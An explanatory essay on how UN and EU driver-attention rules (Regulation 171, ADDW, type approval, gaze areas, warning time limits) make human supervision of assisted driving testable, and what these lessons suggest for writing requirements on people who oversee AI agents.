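# Writing testable requirements for human supervision of AI agents: what driver-attention rules for cars can teach

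## Supervised driving, supervised AI agents and the type-approval system

Human supervision of a machine means that a person watches it carry out a task and steps in when something goes wrong. Many drivers already supervise cars that steer, brake and keep a distance from the vehicle ahead for long stretches, and the law still holds these drivers responsible for the driving. People who use AI agents are moving into a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, in software or in the world, with few or no human instructions between them. The agent does most of the work, while a person, the overseer, must stop, correct or reverse what it does when something goes wrong.

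Whoever writes rules for such an arrangement has to decide when the person counts as supervising, because being present is not enough. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that a US congressman had asked the federal road-safety agency whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. Better machines do not remove this difficulty and may well make it worse. UNECE, the UN commission under which governments negotiate vehicle rules, covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS) in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). These systems steer and control speed continuously while the driver must supervise. In the introduction, UNECE warns that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less over time, sometimes even mistaking it for a self-driving car.

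A general duty to supervise is hard to test. Clause 5.1.1 of Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to design the system so that the driver "remains engaged with the driving task". The EU's 2024 AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can be "effectively overseen" by people while in use. An inspector could not fail a car or an AI system on either phrase alone, because neither specifies what to look at, for how long, or how much of it is enough.

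The clause in Regulation 171 also refers to paragraph 5.5.4.2, which covers driver monitoring and the sequence of warnings. The AI Act's oversight article goes on to list what the overseer should be able to do, but it contains no measured quantity, time limit or test.

### Assisted driving, automated driving and AI agents

Engineers usually use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, to describe how much of the driving a car does. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. For supervision, the important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3.

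At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest, including watching the road and the system. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency, describes the driver's duty as monitoring the surroundings at all times, as if driving by hand. The driver has to notice trouble without relying on the car for a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may watch a film. To hand back control, the car has to issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set time, for example ten seconds, to take over.

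Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD Supervised, is a Level 2 system despite its name. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved it in April 2026, stresses that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them free to take hold of it at once. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, adds that drivers may have to take control before the system prompts them to. Jukka Juhola, a specialist at the agency, calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's "primary means of risk management".

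Regulators have separate rules for cars at Level 3 and above. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. The regulations are not yet in force.

An AI agent's place on such a scale would depend on how its user supervises it. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and the traveller asks an agent, in one sentence, to make new arrangements. The agent reads the cancellation email, compares other flights, books one with a stored card, moves the hotel reservation and writes to the client she was due to meet at nine. If she follows each step on the screen and can interrupt, her position is close to that of a Level 2 driver. If the agent works unwatched and stops to ask her only before it pays, the arrangement looks more like Level 3, because the agent now determines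 when she has to be attentive.

Depending on a setting, the same agent might need a person to watch every action or only to answer when the agent asks. A car is classified before it is sold, and the buyer can learn from the classification what the driver has to do. The AI Act sorts systems mainly by the risk of their use (rebooking a flight would not normally count as high-risk), so its categories don't specify which kind of supervision an agent needs.

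### How type approval works

Type approval is official confirmation that a vehicle design, the "type", meets the legal technical requirements. Once the authority grants it, the maker may build and sell cars that match the design.

To start the procedure under Regulation 171, the manufacturer or its authorised representative applies to the type-approval authority of a country that takes part in the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the UN vehicle regulations. The application includes a documentation package on the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the vehicle. The manufacturer also gives the authority or a technical service a vehicle that represents the type. A technical service is a body that carries out approval tests and checks documents for the authority.

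The technical service does more of its own measurement under some rules than under others. For driver assistance, UNECE combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents with physical tests on a track and on public roads, and requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring the system once customers are using it. For the EU's drowsiness warning, Deans and colleagues found no detailed test procedure of the usual kind. The manufacturer runs the validation study, and the technical service assesses the resulting dossier and repeats the procedure the manufacturer defined.

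Before granting an approval, the authority must check that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep later production in line with the approved design. If the type also meets the requirements, the authority grants the approval, gives it a number and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. It also notifies them of refusals and withdrawals. Every car of an approved type carries a mark consisting of a circle around the letter E and the approving country's number.

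The Dutch approval of Tesla's system shows how much work type approval can involve. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of the authority's own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving, checked how Tesla had collected the data, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. After the approval, it increased the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly. Outsiders can verify little of this, because manufacturers submit commercially sensitive material and RDW does not publish all of it. Popa reported that Tesla had asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

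The UN and the EU each write requirements, and the two sets are linked. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which meets under UNECE, adopts the UN regulations, and participating countries then have six months to object. The draft regulation on automated driving, number 185, is at this stage. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries object within that period, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

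The EU then takes UN regulations into its own approval system, either as requirements for approval or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). The EU also writes its own technical rules, which sometimes become models for UN regulations, as both of its driver-warning rules have.

An approval for one country does not always hold for the whole EU. Tesla's system departs from existing requirements in several respects, so the Dutch authority used an exemption route for new technology. According to Traficom, the applicant must demonstrate safety at least equivalent to that of the current rules, and the Commission can authorise EU-wide approval only after member states have voted by weighted qualified majority. Until then, each country may decide whether to recognise the Dutch approval. If the Commission authorises EU-wide approval, it must also adapt the ordinary rules to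 the new technology, which takes around two years and opens the technology to every manufacturer. Traficom had expected the vote in October 2026, but it had not taken place by the start of December. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) named 15 December as a possible date.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without an approval step of this kind. The supervisory authority checks the vehicles once they are on the road, as RDW points out in its comparison of the two systems. The congressman's question about sleeping drivers came after the cars were already on the road.

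### Design rules, performance-based requirements and process rules

The requirements that a technical service checks differ in what they specify. A design rule specifies what the maker must build or install. Under Regulation 171, for instance, a car with DCAS must have an advanced emergency braking system, and an inspector can check that it is installed.

A performance-based requirement sets a result that the car must show in a test and leaves the design to the maker. Regulation 171, for example, limits lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes. The jerk that the system produces may not exceed an average of 5 metres per second cubed over any half second.

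A process rule requires the maker to do certain work and record it. Makers of these systems must declare the limits beyond which the system no longer works as intended. Where the car cannot detect such a limit, the maker must document this and justify, to the authority's satisfaction, why the system remains safe.

UNECE's wording also indicates how far a test can show whether a requirement is met. "The system shall" introduces something the car must always do, including in all relevant tests. The regulators use "shall aim to" when circumstances may sometimes prevent the car from doing it. They use "shall be designed to" for requirements that are hard to verify from the system's performance, where an assessor learns more by examining the design, for example its control strategies.

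Clause 5.1.1, on keeping the driver engaged, uses the wording "shall be designed to". Under UNECE's key, that wording means a test cannot easily show driver engagement directly, and the regulators added more specific requirements under the clause. The AI Act's duty has much the same form, since it concerns how a provider (the party that places the AI system on the market) designs the system. Without more specific requirements, a provider could try to meet that duty with documents alone.

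Performance-based requirements are also limited to what can be measured when they are written. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation of 13.7.2023* sets requirements for advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), the mandatory system that warns a driver who looks away too long. The Commission wanted the requirements to be technology-neutral, so that makers could develop new methods. It also wanted them to be "realistic and attainable", given how much drivers and seating positions vary and how little experience anyone had with the systems on the market. It therefore confined the rule to long visual distraction, which excludes drivers who look ahead but think about something else.

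### The driver-attention rules by date

Two of the rules below, ADDW and the driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW), apply to new cars in general, including those the driver steers by hand. Regulation 171 concerns drivers who supervise a machine, so it is the most similar to a rule on AI agents. UN Regulation 79, on steering, is older than all of them, and UNECE wrote Regulation 171 partly to allow systems that exceed Regulation 79's limits.

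| Rule | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Predates the other rules; 2021 supplement on the hands-off warning test | Sets requirements for steering, including systems that steer for the driver |
| DDAW, Regulation (EU) 2021/1341 | New types from July 2022; all new vehicles from July 2024 | Warns a sleepy driver |
| ADDW, Regulation (EU) 2023/2590 | New types from 7 July 2024; all new vehicles from 7 July 2026 | Warns a driver who looks away too long |
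| UN Regulation 171 | In force 22 September 2024; first amendments binding from 26 September 2025; second set adopted June 2026 | Governs approval of assistance systems that a driver must supervise |
| UN Regulations 182 and 183 | Adopted March 2026; expected in force 20 October 2026 | Carry DDAW and ADDW into the UN system |

The UN versions of the two warning rules passed by 35 votes to none, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* and *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

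Regulation 171 has been amended more often. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the first amendments, which allowed cars to start manoeuvres themselves and systems to skip some requests to put hands on the wheel. The second set extends such manoeuvres to roads other than highways and, in return, tightens driver monitoring. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the Chinese representative in the working group that drafted the second set asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting task force answered that each new series added use cases and was not meant to repair deficiencies. That explains the frequent amendments but does not answer the question about evidence. The working group's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. Norway's representative liked the stronger monitoring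 but still had reservations, because hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

For the next EU revision, due by July 2027, the European Commission has committed to looking at what it left out of the ADDW rules in 2023, including repeated short glances away from the road and cognitive distraction.

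## Hands and eyes: what regulators measure in place of attention

A car cannot sense attention, so regulators have to choose a measurable substitute, or proxy, from among the force on the steering wheel, the direction of the driver's eyes and the angle of the head. European regulators began with the hands and added the eyes later. The choice matters a great deal because drivers and manufacturers only have to satisfy the proxy.

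### Hands on the wheel

Under UN Regulation 79, the older steering rule, an assistance system had to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, describes the warnings. A driver who let go got a visual warning within 15 seconds, and a red one with a sound after 30. If the driver's hands stayed off for another 30 seconds, the system switched itself off, by which time a car at 120 km/h would have travelled two kilometres since the driver let go.

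A rule-writer would like this check because a hand is either on the wheel or off it, and an inspector with a stopwatch can see whether the warning comes in time. But the car detects only some effect that a hand has on the wheel, and Mütze writes that in some cars a weight on the wheel has the same effect. He also points to a video in which most of the hands-on systems kept working with nobody in the driver's seat, though the cars were American versions and he grants that only a highly motivated driver would go to such trouble.

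Cheating is probably a smaller problem than distraction that the hands-on check can't detect. An honest driver can rest one hand on the wheel, type with the other, and still pass. According to Mütze, reading and writing texts on a handheld phone raises the risk of a crash sixfold, and dialling raises it twelvefold.

The Dutch Safety Board had reached a similar view in 2019 in *Who is in control?*, the report of a two-year study that included investigations of several crashes. According to Mütze, the board concluded that Regulation 79 had serious shortcomings, including weak provisions for keeping the driver attentive. It found that drivers overestimated, misunderstood and misused the systems, and disengaged from driving.

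After this, UNECE kept the hands-on check in Regulation 171, with shorter waits, and added a second check on where the driver is looking.

### Why the eyes come first and the head second

Much of the groundwork on gaze came from the EU, which decided in 2019 that new vehicles must warn distracted drivers. The European Commission hired TRL, a British transport research laboratory, to find out how they could do this, and published the findings in 2021 as the *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*.

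TRL distinguished four kinds of distraction. A driver's eyes may leave the road, a noise may draw attention away, the hands may leave the controls, or the mind may be on something else. TRL concentrated on the eyes because driving is mainly a visual task and activities that take the eyes off the road appear to be the most dangerous.

To learn what was technically possible, TRL consulted seven carmakers, six suppliers and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Every system it heard about used a camera to watch the driver, but the developers disagreed about what the camera should track. Tracking the eyes is most accurate, but glasses, make-up, squinting or direct sunlight can hide them. The head is easier to see, but tracking it gives only a rough estimate of where the driver is looking, since people often move their eyes without moving their heads. A head tracker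 would not detect a driver glancing down at a phone with a still head.

The developers also contradicted one another about the limits of their systems. One might report that glasses sometimes hid the eyes from its camera but make-up did not, and another might report the reverse. TRL recommended that systems track the eyes, and switch to tracking the head when they can't see the eyes. This works well for brief interruptions, such as a look over the shoulder, but less well when a driver wears sunglasses that block infrared light, because the car may then have to guess where the driver is looking from the position of the head for several hours.

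TRL and the German firm fka revisited the subject in a second study, *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction* (Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022). It looked at more direct measures of a driver's state, including brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance. Researchers usually take these measurements in simulators, using body sensors that nobody could expect ordinary drivers to wear. Methods for detecting a wandering mind were also not yet robust enough.

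The study also discusses a different idea of attention, Kircher and Ahlstrom's theory of Minimum Required Attention. Under this theory, a driver is attentive as long as they take in enough information for the situation, whatever else they may be doing. A computer version of the theory keeps a separate buffer for each place that needs checking, such as the windscreen and each mirror. A buffer fills while the driver looks at its target and drains while they look elsewhere. If any buffer empties, the driver counts as inattentive. The set of buffers changes with the road, so a slip road may add a requirement to check the mirrors.

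This seems closer to what a driving instructor means by attention than anything in the current rules. Laxton and colleagues objected that the theory lacks actual metrics, and companies told them that warnings adapted to context in this way still needed research. An authority could not approve a car against such a definition until somebody had set how fast each buffer drains on each kind of road. The Commission chose a cruder approach that a laboratory could check, dividing the inside of the car into areas and making the driver's gaze in one of them trigger a warning.

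### Three areas and two angles

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) contain the geometry for the distraction warning, ADDW. All the angles are measured from the ocular reference point, a single eye position that designers use for the whole vehicle. In a passenger car, it lies 635 millimetres directly above a fixed reference point of the driver's seat. Few drivers have their eyes exactly there, but a fixed point gives every laboratory the same angles.

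| Area | Where it lies, seen from the ocular reference point | Must a long look there trigger a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | The roof, and everything more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead | No |
| Area 2 | The windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10 degrees around them | No |
| Area 3 | Everything below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downward, except what belongs to Area 1 or Area 2 | Yes |

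A manufacturer may add parts of the first two areas to Area 3, but does not have to.

The Commission defines Area 1 as the "overlap" of the roof and the zone beyond 55 degrees, which taken literally would include only the outer parts of the roof. The UK Government, in its account of the rule, takes Area 1 to mean both the roof and the space behind the driver's forward view, which must be what the Commission intended.

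The distances in this example are invented but plausible. At a point 70 centimetres in front of the driver's eyes, the 30-degree plane is about 40 centimetres below eye level. A phone in the lap, perhaps 40 centimetres forward and 60 down, is far below the plane and therefore in Area 3. A navigation screen 70 centimetres forward and 30 down is above the plane. If the screen is also more than 10 degrees below the edge of the windscreen, it is in none of the three areas, and the car does not have to warn the driver however long he stares at it.

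The 30-degree figure comes from a 2008 Commission recommendation that manufacturers place displays with driving information within about 30 degrees below the driver's normal forward view. Laxton and colleagues reasoned that if manufacturers follow this advice, drivers need nothing below that angle to drive, so a long look down there is very likely a distraction. They noted that the advice applies mostly to passenger vehicles, although the ADDW rule also covers lorries and buses.

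Human vision provides a second reason. TRL's earlier study for the European Commission puts the start of peripheral vision at about 30 degrees from the line of sight. It reaches 100 degrees or more to the side but only about 60 degrees upward. A driver who looks sideways can keep some awareness of the road, but TRL judges that one who looks down at a device has none. Warnings in Area 3 are also the least likely to be false, and carmakers worried a good deal about false alarms because an annoyed driver may switch the system off.

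### What the Commission left out

Laxton and colleagues had proposed a wider scheme, with "transition areas" between the areas where a driver is probably attentive and those where he is probably distracted. The transition areas included the mirrors, the instruments, the heating controls and the infotainment screen. Drivers need to look at these briefly, but a long look is still dangerous, and several of the studies Laxton and colleagues reviewed suggested a limit of two seconds.

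The Commission's working group could not agree on the transition areas. Some members wanted a grey zone in which manufacturers could give a warning but did not have to. Others wanted no grey zone, and warnings only for the areas of near-certain distraction. The companies that asked for simpler areas and longer time limits argued that these would reduce false alarms. According to Laxton and colleagues, the companies provided no internal studies or other evidence for this.

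The draft regulation attached to the study still included a warning trigger for the disputed middle ground. At 20 km/h or more, a car would have had to warn a driver who looked away from the windscreen and front windows for six seconds, no matter where else the driver looked. This would have covered a driver absorbed in the central screen or turned round to a child in the back. The draft put the speed and the time in square brackets because the group was still discussing them.

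In the final text, the European Commission kept the six-second limit from 20 km/h but applied it only to gazes into Area 3. The final version therefore requires far less than the draft, even though the speeds and time limits are the same. The Commission also narrowed the distracted area at the sides, from 90 degrees off straight ahead, measured at the driver's eyes, to 55.

In January 2023, while the Commission's fourth draft was circulating, ETSC (2023) wrote to the Commission and the member states' representatives to object that the rule effectively covered only the driver's lap and feet and the equivalent space on the passenger's side. The draft required no warning when a driver took a long look at the dashboard, the infotainment screen or a phone in the same area, or turned towards the back of the car. Suppliers had told ETSC that turning, at least, was rather easy to detect, and that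 the draft reflected years-old technology.

This seems to conflict with the carmakers' complaint that the technology was immature, but both may have been right. TRL had noticed the same disagreement in 2021. Suppliers, who sell the component that estimates where a driver is looking, reported that it worked. Carmakers, who have to turn those estimates into a warning that customers will tolerate, were still getting too many false alarms and misses.

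ETSC's "laps and feet" criticism is slightly too harsh on the final text, because the places a test driver has to look at include the gear shifter, the heating controls and the infotainment display, as far as they lie within Area 3. A screen mounted low can therefore be covered, while the same screen mounted higher is exempt. The Commission itself advises manufacturers to put displays high up, near the driver's line of sight, so those who follow the advice are the least likely to have to provide a warning about the screen.

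The objection holds for phones. Mütze observes that distracted drivers often hold or mount their phones at dashboard height. He expects systems that meet only the EU's minimum to be "virtually useless".

### Disengagement in Regulation 171

UNECE wrote Regulation 171 at about the same time, but with the opposite default. The ADDW rule lets a driver look anywhere except Area 3, while Regulation 171 counts the driver as looking away unless they are looking at something relevant to the driving task. The ADDW rule therefore doesn't cover a driver looking at a phone at dashboard height, because that position is outside Area 3. Under Regulation 171, this would count as looking away unless someone could argue that the phone's position was relevant to driving. Anyone writing rules for people who oversee AI agents will have to choose between the same two defaults.

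The regulation's central term is driver disengagement, which UNECE defines as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. The term therefore refers to the system's assessment of the driver, not the driver's actual state of mind. The system must monitor for two kinds of disengagement.

Motoric disengagement is simple. A driver who has taken their hands off the steering control is motorically disengaged.

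Visual disengagement means that the driver's gaze or head points away from every area that currently matters for driving. The system must at least use eye gaze to detect this. It may also use head posture when it cannot determine gaze, a fallback TRL had recommended, or when head posture shows the disengagement sooner. If the system detects that it temporarily cannot determine where the driver is looking, it must not steer the car out of its lane.

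The manufacturer decides which areas are task-relevant and when, and describes them to the approval authority. While UNECE was still drafting the regulation, ETSC saw a risk that a manufacturer could declare the whole infotainment screen relevant, because these screens now often show driving information. A driver choosing music on the screen would then have counted as attentive. ETSC proposed that the dashboard should never count as a task-relevant area, and UNECE put this into the regulation. The clause names the "dashboard and instrument panel", which Mütze takes to include the screens.

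Under a strict reading, a driver who checks the speedometer is looking away from the driving task. This does little harm in practice, because the first warning comes only after a few seconds, which is longer than anyone needs to read a speed. Mütze says that if a driver has to look at a display for more than two seconds to understand a message, the manufacturer should redesign the display.

The exclusion is based on gaze direction, which leaves at least one gap. A phone held up in front of the windscreen lies in the same direction as the road, so the driver's gaze alone may not reveal that they are using it. Laxton and colleagues describe Euro NCAP's 2023 scheme as treating phone use as a separate type of distraction with its own tests.

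A manufacturer may switch off the ADDW warning while an assistance system with suitable monitoring of its own is active. The odd result of the two rules is that a driver who stares at the central screen must get a warning while the car is helping to steer, but need not get one while steering by hand. Part of the difference may be defensible, since drivers are more inclined to look away when the car assists them. But a long look at a screen is hardly safer for someone who has to do all the steering, and Mütze wants the Commission to raise its rule to the standard of Regulation 171. He prefers the Commission's limit on the length of a glance, which is stricter than Regulation 171's at higher speeds.

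### When a look back counts

A rule that times glances also needs to define when a glance has ended, or a driver could restart the clock by looking up for an instant. Under Regulation 171, the driver counts as re-engaged once their gaze or head has returned to a relevant area for long enough to suit the situation, and for at least 200 milliseconds. That minimum is shorter than a typical fixation, the short pause in which the eyes rest on one thing, which Laxton and colleagues put at 250 milliseconds. The ADDW rule has a weaker version of the same safeguard. The manufacturer decides how brief a look away from Area 3 the clock will ignore, but must set that limit to at least 50 milliseconds.

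In its 2021 study, TRL found that drivers who do something else at the wheel mostly switch back and forth between that task and the road until they have finished. Neither minimum does much about this pattern, and few of the systems TRL heard about tried to detect it. One difficulty is that good driving can involve the same movements. Someone preparing to change lanes on a busy motorway makes quick glances between mirror and road that resemble those of someone reading a message. To tell the two apart, the car would need precise gaze measurements and some information about what the driver intends.

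Unlike the Commission, UNECE included repeated glances. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have strategies for several short looks away in succession, and gives two examples: the car may require a longer look back before it treats the driver as re-engaged, or it may immediately prompt the driver to look at the road. The regulation sets no number of glances and no period in which to count them, so manufacturers can comply with quite different systems.

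Regulators could write a more exact rule. Laxton and colleagues describe a 2013 warning system, by Ahlstrom and two colleagues, with a two-second buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks at the road. If it refills as fast as it drains, consider a driver who looks at a phone for 1.5 seconds, at the road for half a second, and then at the phone again. The buffer falls from 2 seconds to 0.5, climbs back to 1, and runs out one second into the second glance. A clock that restarted with each glance would never reach a limit of several seconds if the glances stayed this short. An inspector could test the buffer as easily as the clock if the regulator fixed its size and refill rate.

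### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even a perfect measurement of gaze would show only where the driver's eyes point. UNECE acknowledges this in the introduction to Regulation 171, which says that the monitoring system looks for physical signs and is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". In *General Safety Regulation*, Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) had already examined how a more automated car (Level 3 or 4) could make sure that its driver was ready to take over. They found that the technology could not monitor cognitive attention continuously and reliably. The ADDW rule allows manufacturers to add warnings for cognitive distraction but does not require them to.

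People can look at something and fail to see it. *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving* (Strayer, Drews and Johnston, 2003) describes an experiment in which people drove past billboards in a simulator, some of them while talking on a hands-free phone. In a surprise test afterwards, those who had been on the phone recognised fewer of the billboards. Eye-tracking data showed that they had looked at the billboards but taken in less. They also reacted more slowly when the car in front braked.

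A recognition test measures memory, so these drivers may have seen the billboards and forgotten them. The researchers therefore added a test of implicit memory, which does not depend on deliberate recall. The conversation impaired implicit memory too, even for things directly in the driver's line of sight, so simple forgetting is a less likely explanation. The participants were driving a simulator by hand, and someone supervising an assistance system may behave differently. But a driver on a hands-free call still has both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and would pass both of Regulation 171's checks.

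The two checks are much better at showing that a driver is not supervising than at showing that he is. It is fairly safe to conclude that a driver who has been looking into his lap for several seconds is not watching the traffic, but one who is looking at the road may or may not be paying attention to it. UNECE's wording is consistent with this. The car may begin to change lanes only if the driver "is not detected to be disengaged", which is a much weaker condition than detecting that he is paying attention.

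## Time limits, warnings and the automatic stop

Once a car detects that the driver is looking away or has let go of the wheel, it has to react within a set time. An inspector can check these times with a stopwatch, which makes them the most testable part of the vehicle rules. They are also among the most disputed, because a long wait gives a distracted driver more time to crash, while a short one annoys drivers who only glanced away.

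### The limits side by side

| Rule | What starts the clock | Latest first warning | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79 | Hands off the wheel | 15 s | Red warning with sound at 30 s; system switches off at about 60 s |
| ADDW, from 50 km/h | Gaze in Area 3, the low part of the cabin | 3.5 s (5 s in difficult conditions) | Warning may grow stronger |
| ADDW, from 20 km/h up to 50 km/h | Gaze in Area 3 | 6 s (7.5 s in difficult conditions) | Warning may grow stronger |
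| Regulation 171, eyes, above 10 km/h | Gaze away from everything relevant to driving | 5 s | Stronger warnings, then an automatic stop |
| Regulation 171, hands, above 10 km/h | Hands off the wheel | 5 s, or 10 s if the eyes are on the road | Stronger warning 10 s later, then an automatic stop |

The European Commission allows ADDW systems an additional 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, in which something about the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings affects the system. The manufacturer declares the limits of these situations, so it partly determines when the allowed time rises from 3.5 seconds to five. The system also has up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself after the car first reaches 20 km/h.

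The timer runs at any speed as long as the system is on and can measure the driver's gaze. Suppose a driver looks into his lap at 45 km/h and passes 50 km/h four seconds later, still looking down. The warning is then due immediately, because he has already looked down for longer than the 3.5-second limit.

The ADDW system can only warn the driver, who can switch it off until the next time the car starts. Under Regulation 171, the car stops automatically if the driver ignores the warnings.

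### From the first request to the stop

UNECE Regulation 171 has three kinds of warning. A hands-on request may begin as a symbol on the display. An eyes-on request also needs a sound or a vibration, unless the system can confirm that the driver has seen the symbol, because a driver looking elsewhere would probably miss it. A direct control alert instructs the driver to immediately take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance.

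Suppose a driver keeps her hands on the wheel, looks down at a phone and does not look up again. The table shows the latest time each step may begin and how far the car has travelled by then at a constant speed.

| Time since she looked away | Step | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Eyes-on request | 69 m | 181 m |
| 8 s | Stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 111 m | 289 m |
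| 13 s | Direct control alert | 181 m | 469 m |
| 18 s | Stopping response | 250 m | 650 m |

The stopping response is due ten seconds after the first escalated warning, which here came at eight seconds. During the first 13 seconds, she can end the sequence by looking back at the road. After the direct control alert, she has to take control as instructed. UNECE also requires that a driver be able to override the system's steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

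By the same calculation, the system starts the stopping response 25 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel, or after 30 seconds if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road.

Manufacturers may be stricter by starting at a later stage of the sequence, skipping stages or giving several warnings at once. They may also suppress or delay a warning while another is active, so the times in the table apply to a simple case with one kind of disengagement.

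The car only begins to stop 18 seconds after the driver last looked at the road. If it was travelling at 130 km/h and then braked at 2 metres per second squared, a gentle rate assumed here for illustration, it would need another 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop. By then it would have covered almost a kilometre since the driver last looked.

Even so, stopping is a clear improvement on Regulation 79, under which the system switched itself off and left nobody steering. Under Regulation 171, the car activates a "risk mitigation function", which UNECE took from a later version of Regulation 79, and comes to a safe stop. If the car can propose or start lane changes in normal use, it must also be able to change lanes during such a stop on a highway, and should move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where possible and safe.

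Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a system falls back to when supervision fails. As with cars, switching off an AI agent is not always safe. An agent that stops halfway through rebooking a trip might leave the traveller with a new flight and a hotel room for the wrong night.

### When the system has to stay off

Regulation 171 also requires the system to be off every time the car starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. Before it may steer, the driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must be able to monitor whether the driver is disengaged. If a condition for staying active is no longer met, the system must end its assistance in a safe and timely way. However, the car may continue in its lane during a temporary loss of the visual check.

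This makes supervision a condition of the assistance. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a rule that it may not start or continue unless the software that checks on the overseer is working. An inspector could test this rule by disabling that software and watching what the agent does.

UNECE requires manufacturers to block the system when a driver shows prolonged insufficient engagement, at the latest once this has triggered more than one stopping response. The block lasts until the end of the current run cycle, roughly until the driver switches the car off.

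This minimum is rather lenient. A driver who looks away for 12 seconds, looks up when the car warns him, and looks down again never triggers a stopping response. He could repeat this for an entire long journey without the lockout becoming mandatory. The regulation does require a strategy against repeated short looks away, but 12 seconds is not short. A manufacturer may lock him out earlier, though it has a commercial reason not to annoy its customers.

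### Two seconds, three and a half or five

Critics of these limits usually cite a two-second threshold from a naturalistic driving study, which used cameras and sensors to record people's everyday driving. Mütze reports that this 2006 study, by Klauer and colleagues, found that glances of more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. He concludes that Regulation 171 lets drivers look away for two and a half times as long as is safe. Before the January 2024 vote on the regulation, he asked countries to reduce the limit to 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two.

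Klauer and colleagues added up the time drivers spent looking away over several seconds of driving, so their two seconds could come from several short glances. Their result is therefore at least as much evidence against a clock that restarts after every glance as against a five-second limit. A buffer like Ahlstrom's would be closer to what they measured.

The study supports the view that long glances are dangerous, but it isn't enough to determine when a car should warn the driver. That also depends on how many crashes an earlier warning would prevent and how drivers would respond to more frequent warnings. The drivers in the study were also steering by hand. An assistance system keeps the car in its lane while the driver looks away, which should make some glances less dangerous. But assisted drivers are more inclined to do other things, which Mütze sees as a reason for a shorter limit.

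A regulator could also derive a time limit from the hazard. The reaction time budget is the time a person has to notice, decide and act between the first sign of a fault and the harm. Suppose an assistance system fails to recognise a barrier that comes into view six seconds before impact, just as the driver looks down. A warning after five seconds leaves her one second to look up, understand the situation and steer. A warning after 3.5 seconds leaves her 2.5 seconds, and a warning after two seconds leaves her four.

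UNECE comes close to this reasoning in its controllability clause, which requires the system's actions to take the driver's potential reaction time into account so that the driver can intervene safely "at any time". The clause gives no figure for that reaction time and is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets the driver look elsewhere for five seconds without a warning. According to Mütze, the drafters reached five seconds by adding the ADDW rule's 3.5 seconds to its extra 1.5, and called this a simplification. He objects that the extra time was meant for exceptional conditions and that Regulation 171 now grants it in all conditions. This is an opponent's account of the drafting, though the two figures do add up to five seconds.

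Companies asked for longer limits because they feared that false alarms would put drivers off. The European Commission shared at least that concern, since it requires ADDW systems to minimise false alarms in real driving.

Measurement error makes short limits harder to meet. If a system misjudges the length of a glance by up to half a second, then under a two-second limit it will sometimes warn drivers after 1.5 seconds, when they may already be looking back at the road. The same error matters much less with a five-second limit. The Commission allows for this error by adding a buffer to the limit in tests.

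The argument about acceptance is more convincing for ADDW than for Regulation 171. A driver who dislikes the ADDW warning can turn it off, but a driver using DCAS can't turn off the monitoring and keep the assistance. An irritated driver can steer by hand instead, which is a good outcome for a rule about supervision. The remaining risk is that some drivers will try to trick the monitoring.

The ADDW limit of six seconds at lower speeds is the hardest to defend. Mütze argues that it should be shorter than the limit for faster roads, because people drive at 20 to 50 km/h in built-up areas, among cyclists and playing children. Lower speed makes up for the extra seconds only at the bottom of that range. At 50 km/h, a car travels 49 metres in the 3.5 seconds that the stricter limit allows. Under the six-second limit, a car travels 33 metres at 20 km/h, but more than 49 metres at speeds above about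 29 km/h. A driver at 49 km/h can cover 82 metres before the warning, as far as a driver at 84 km/h.

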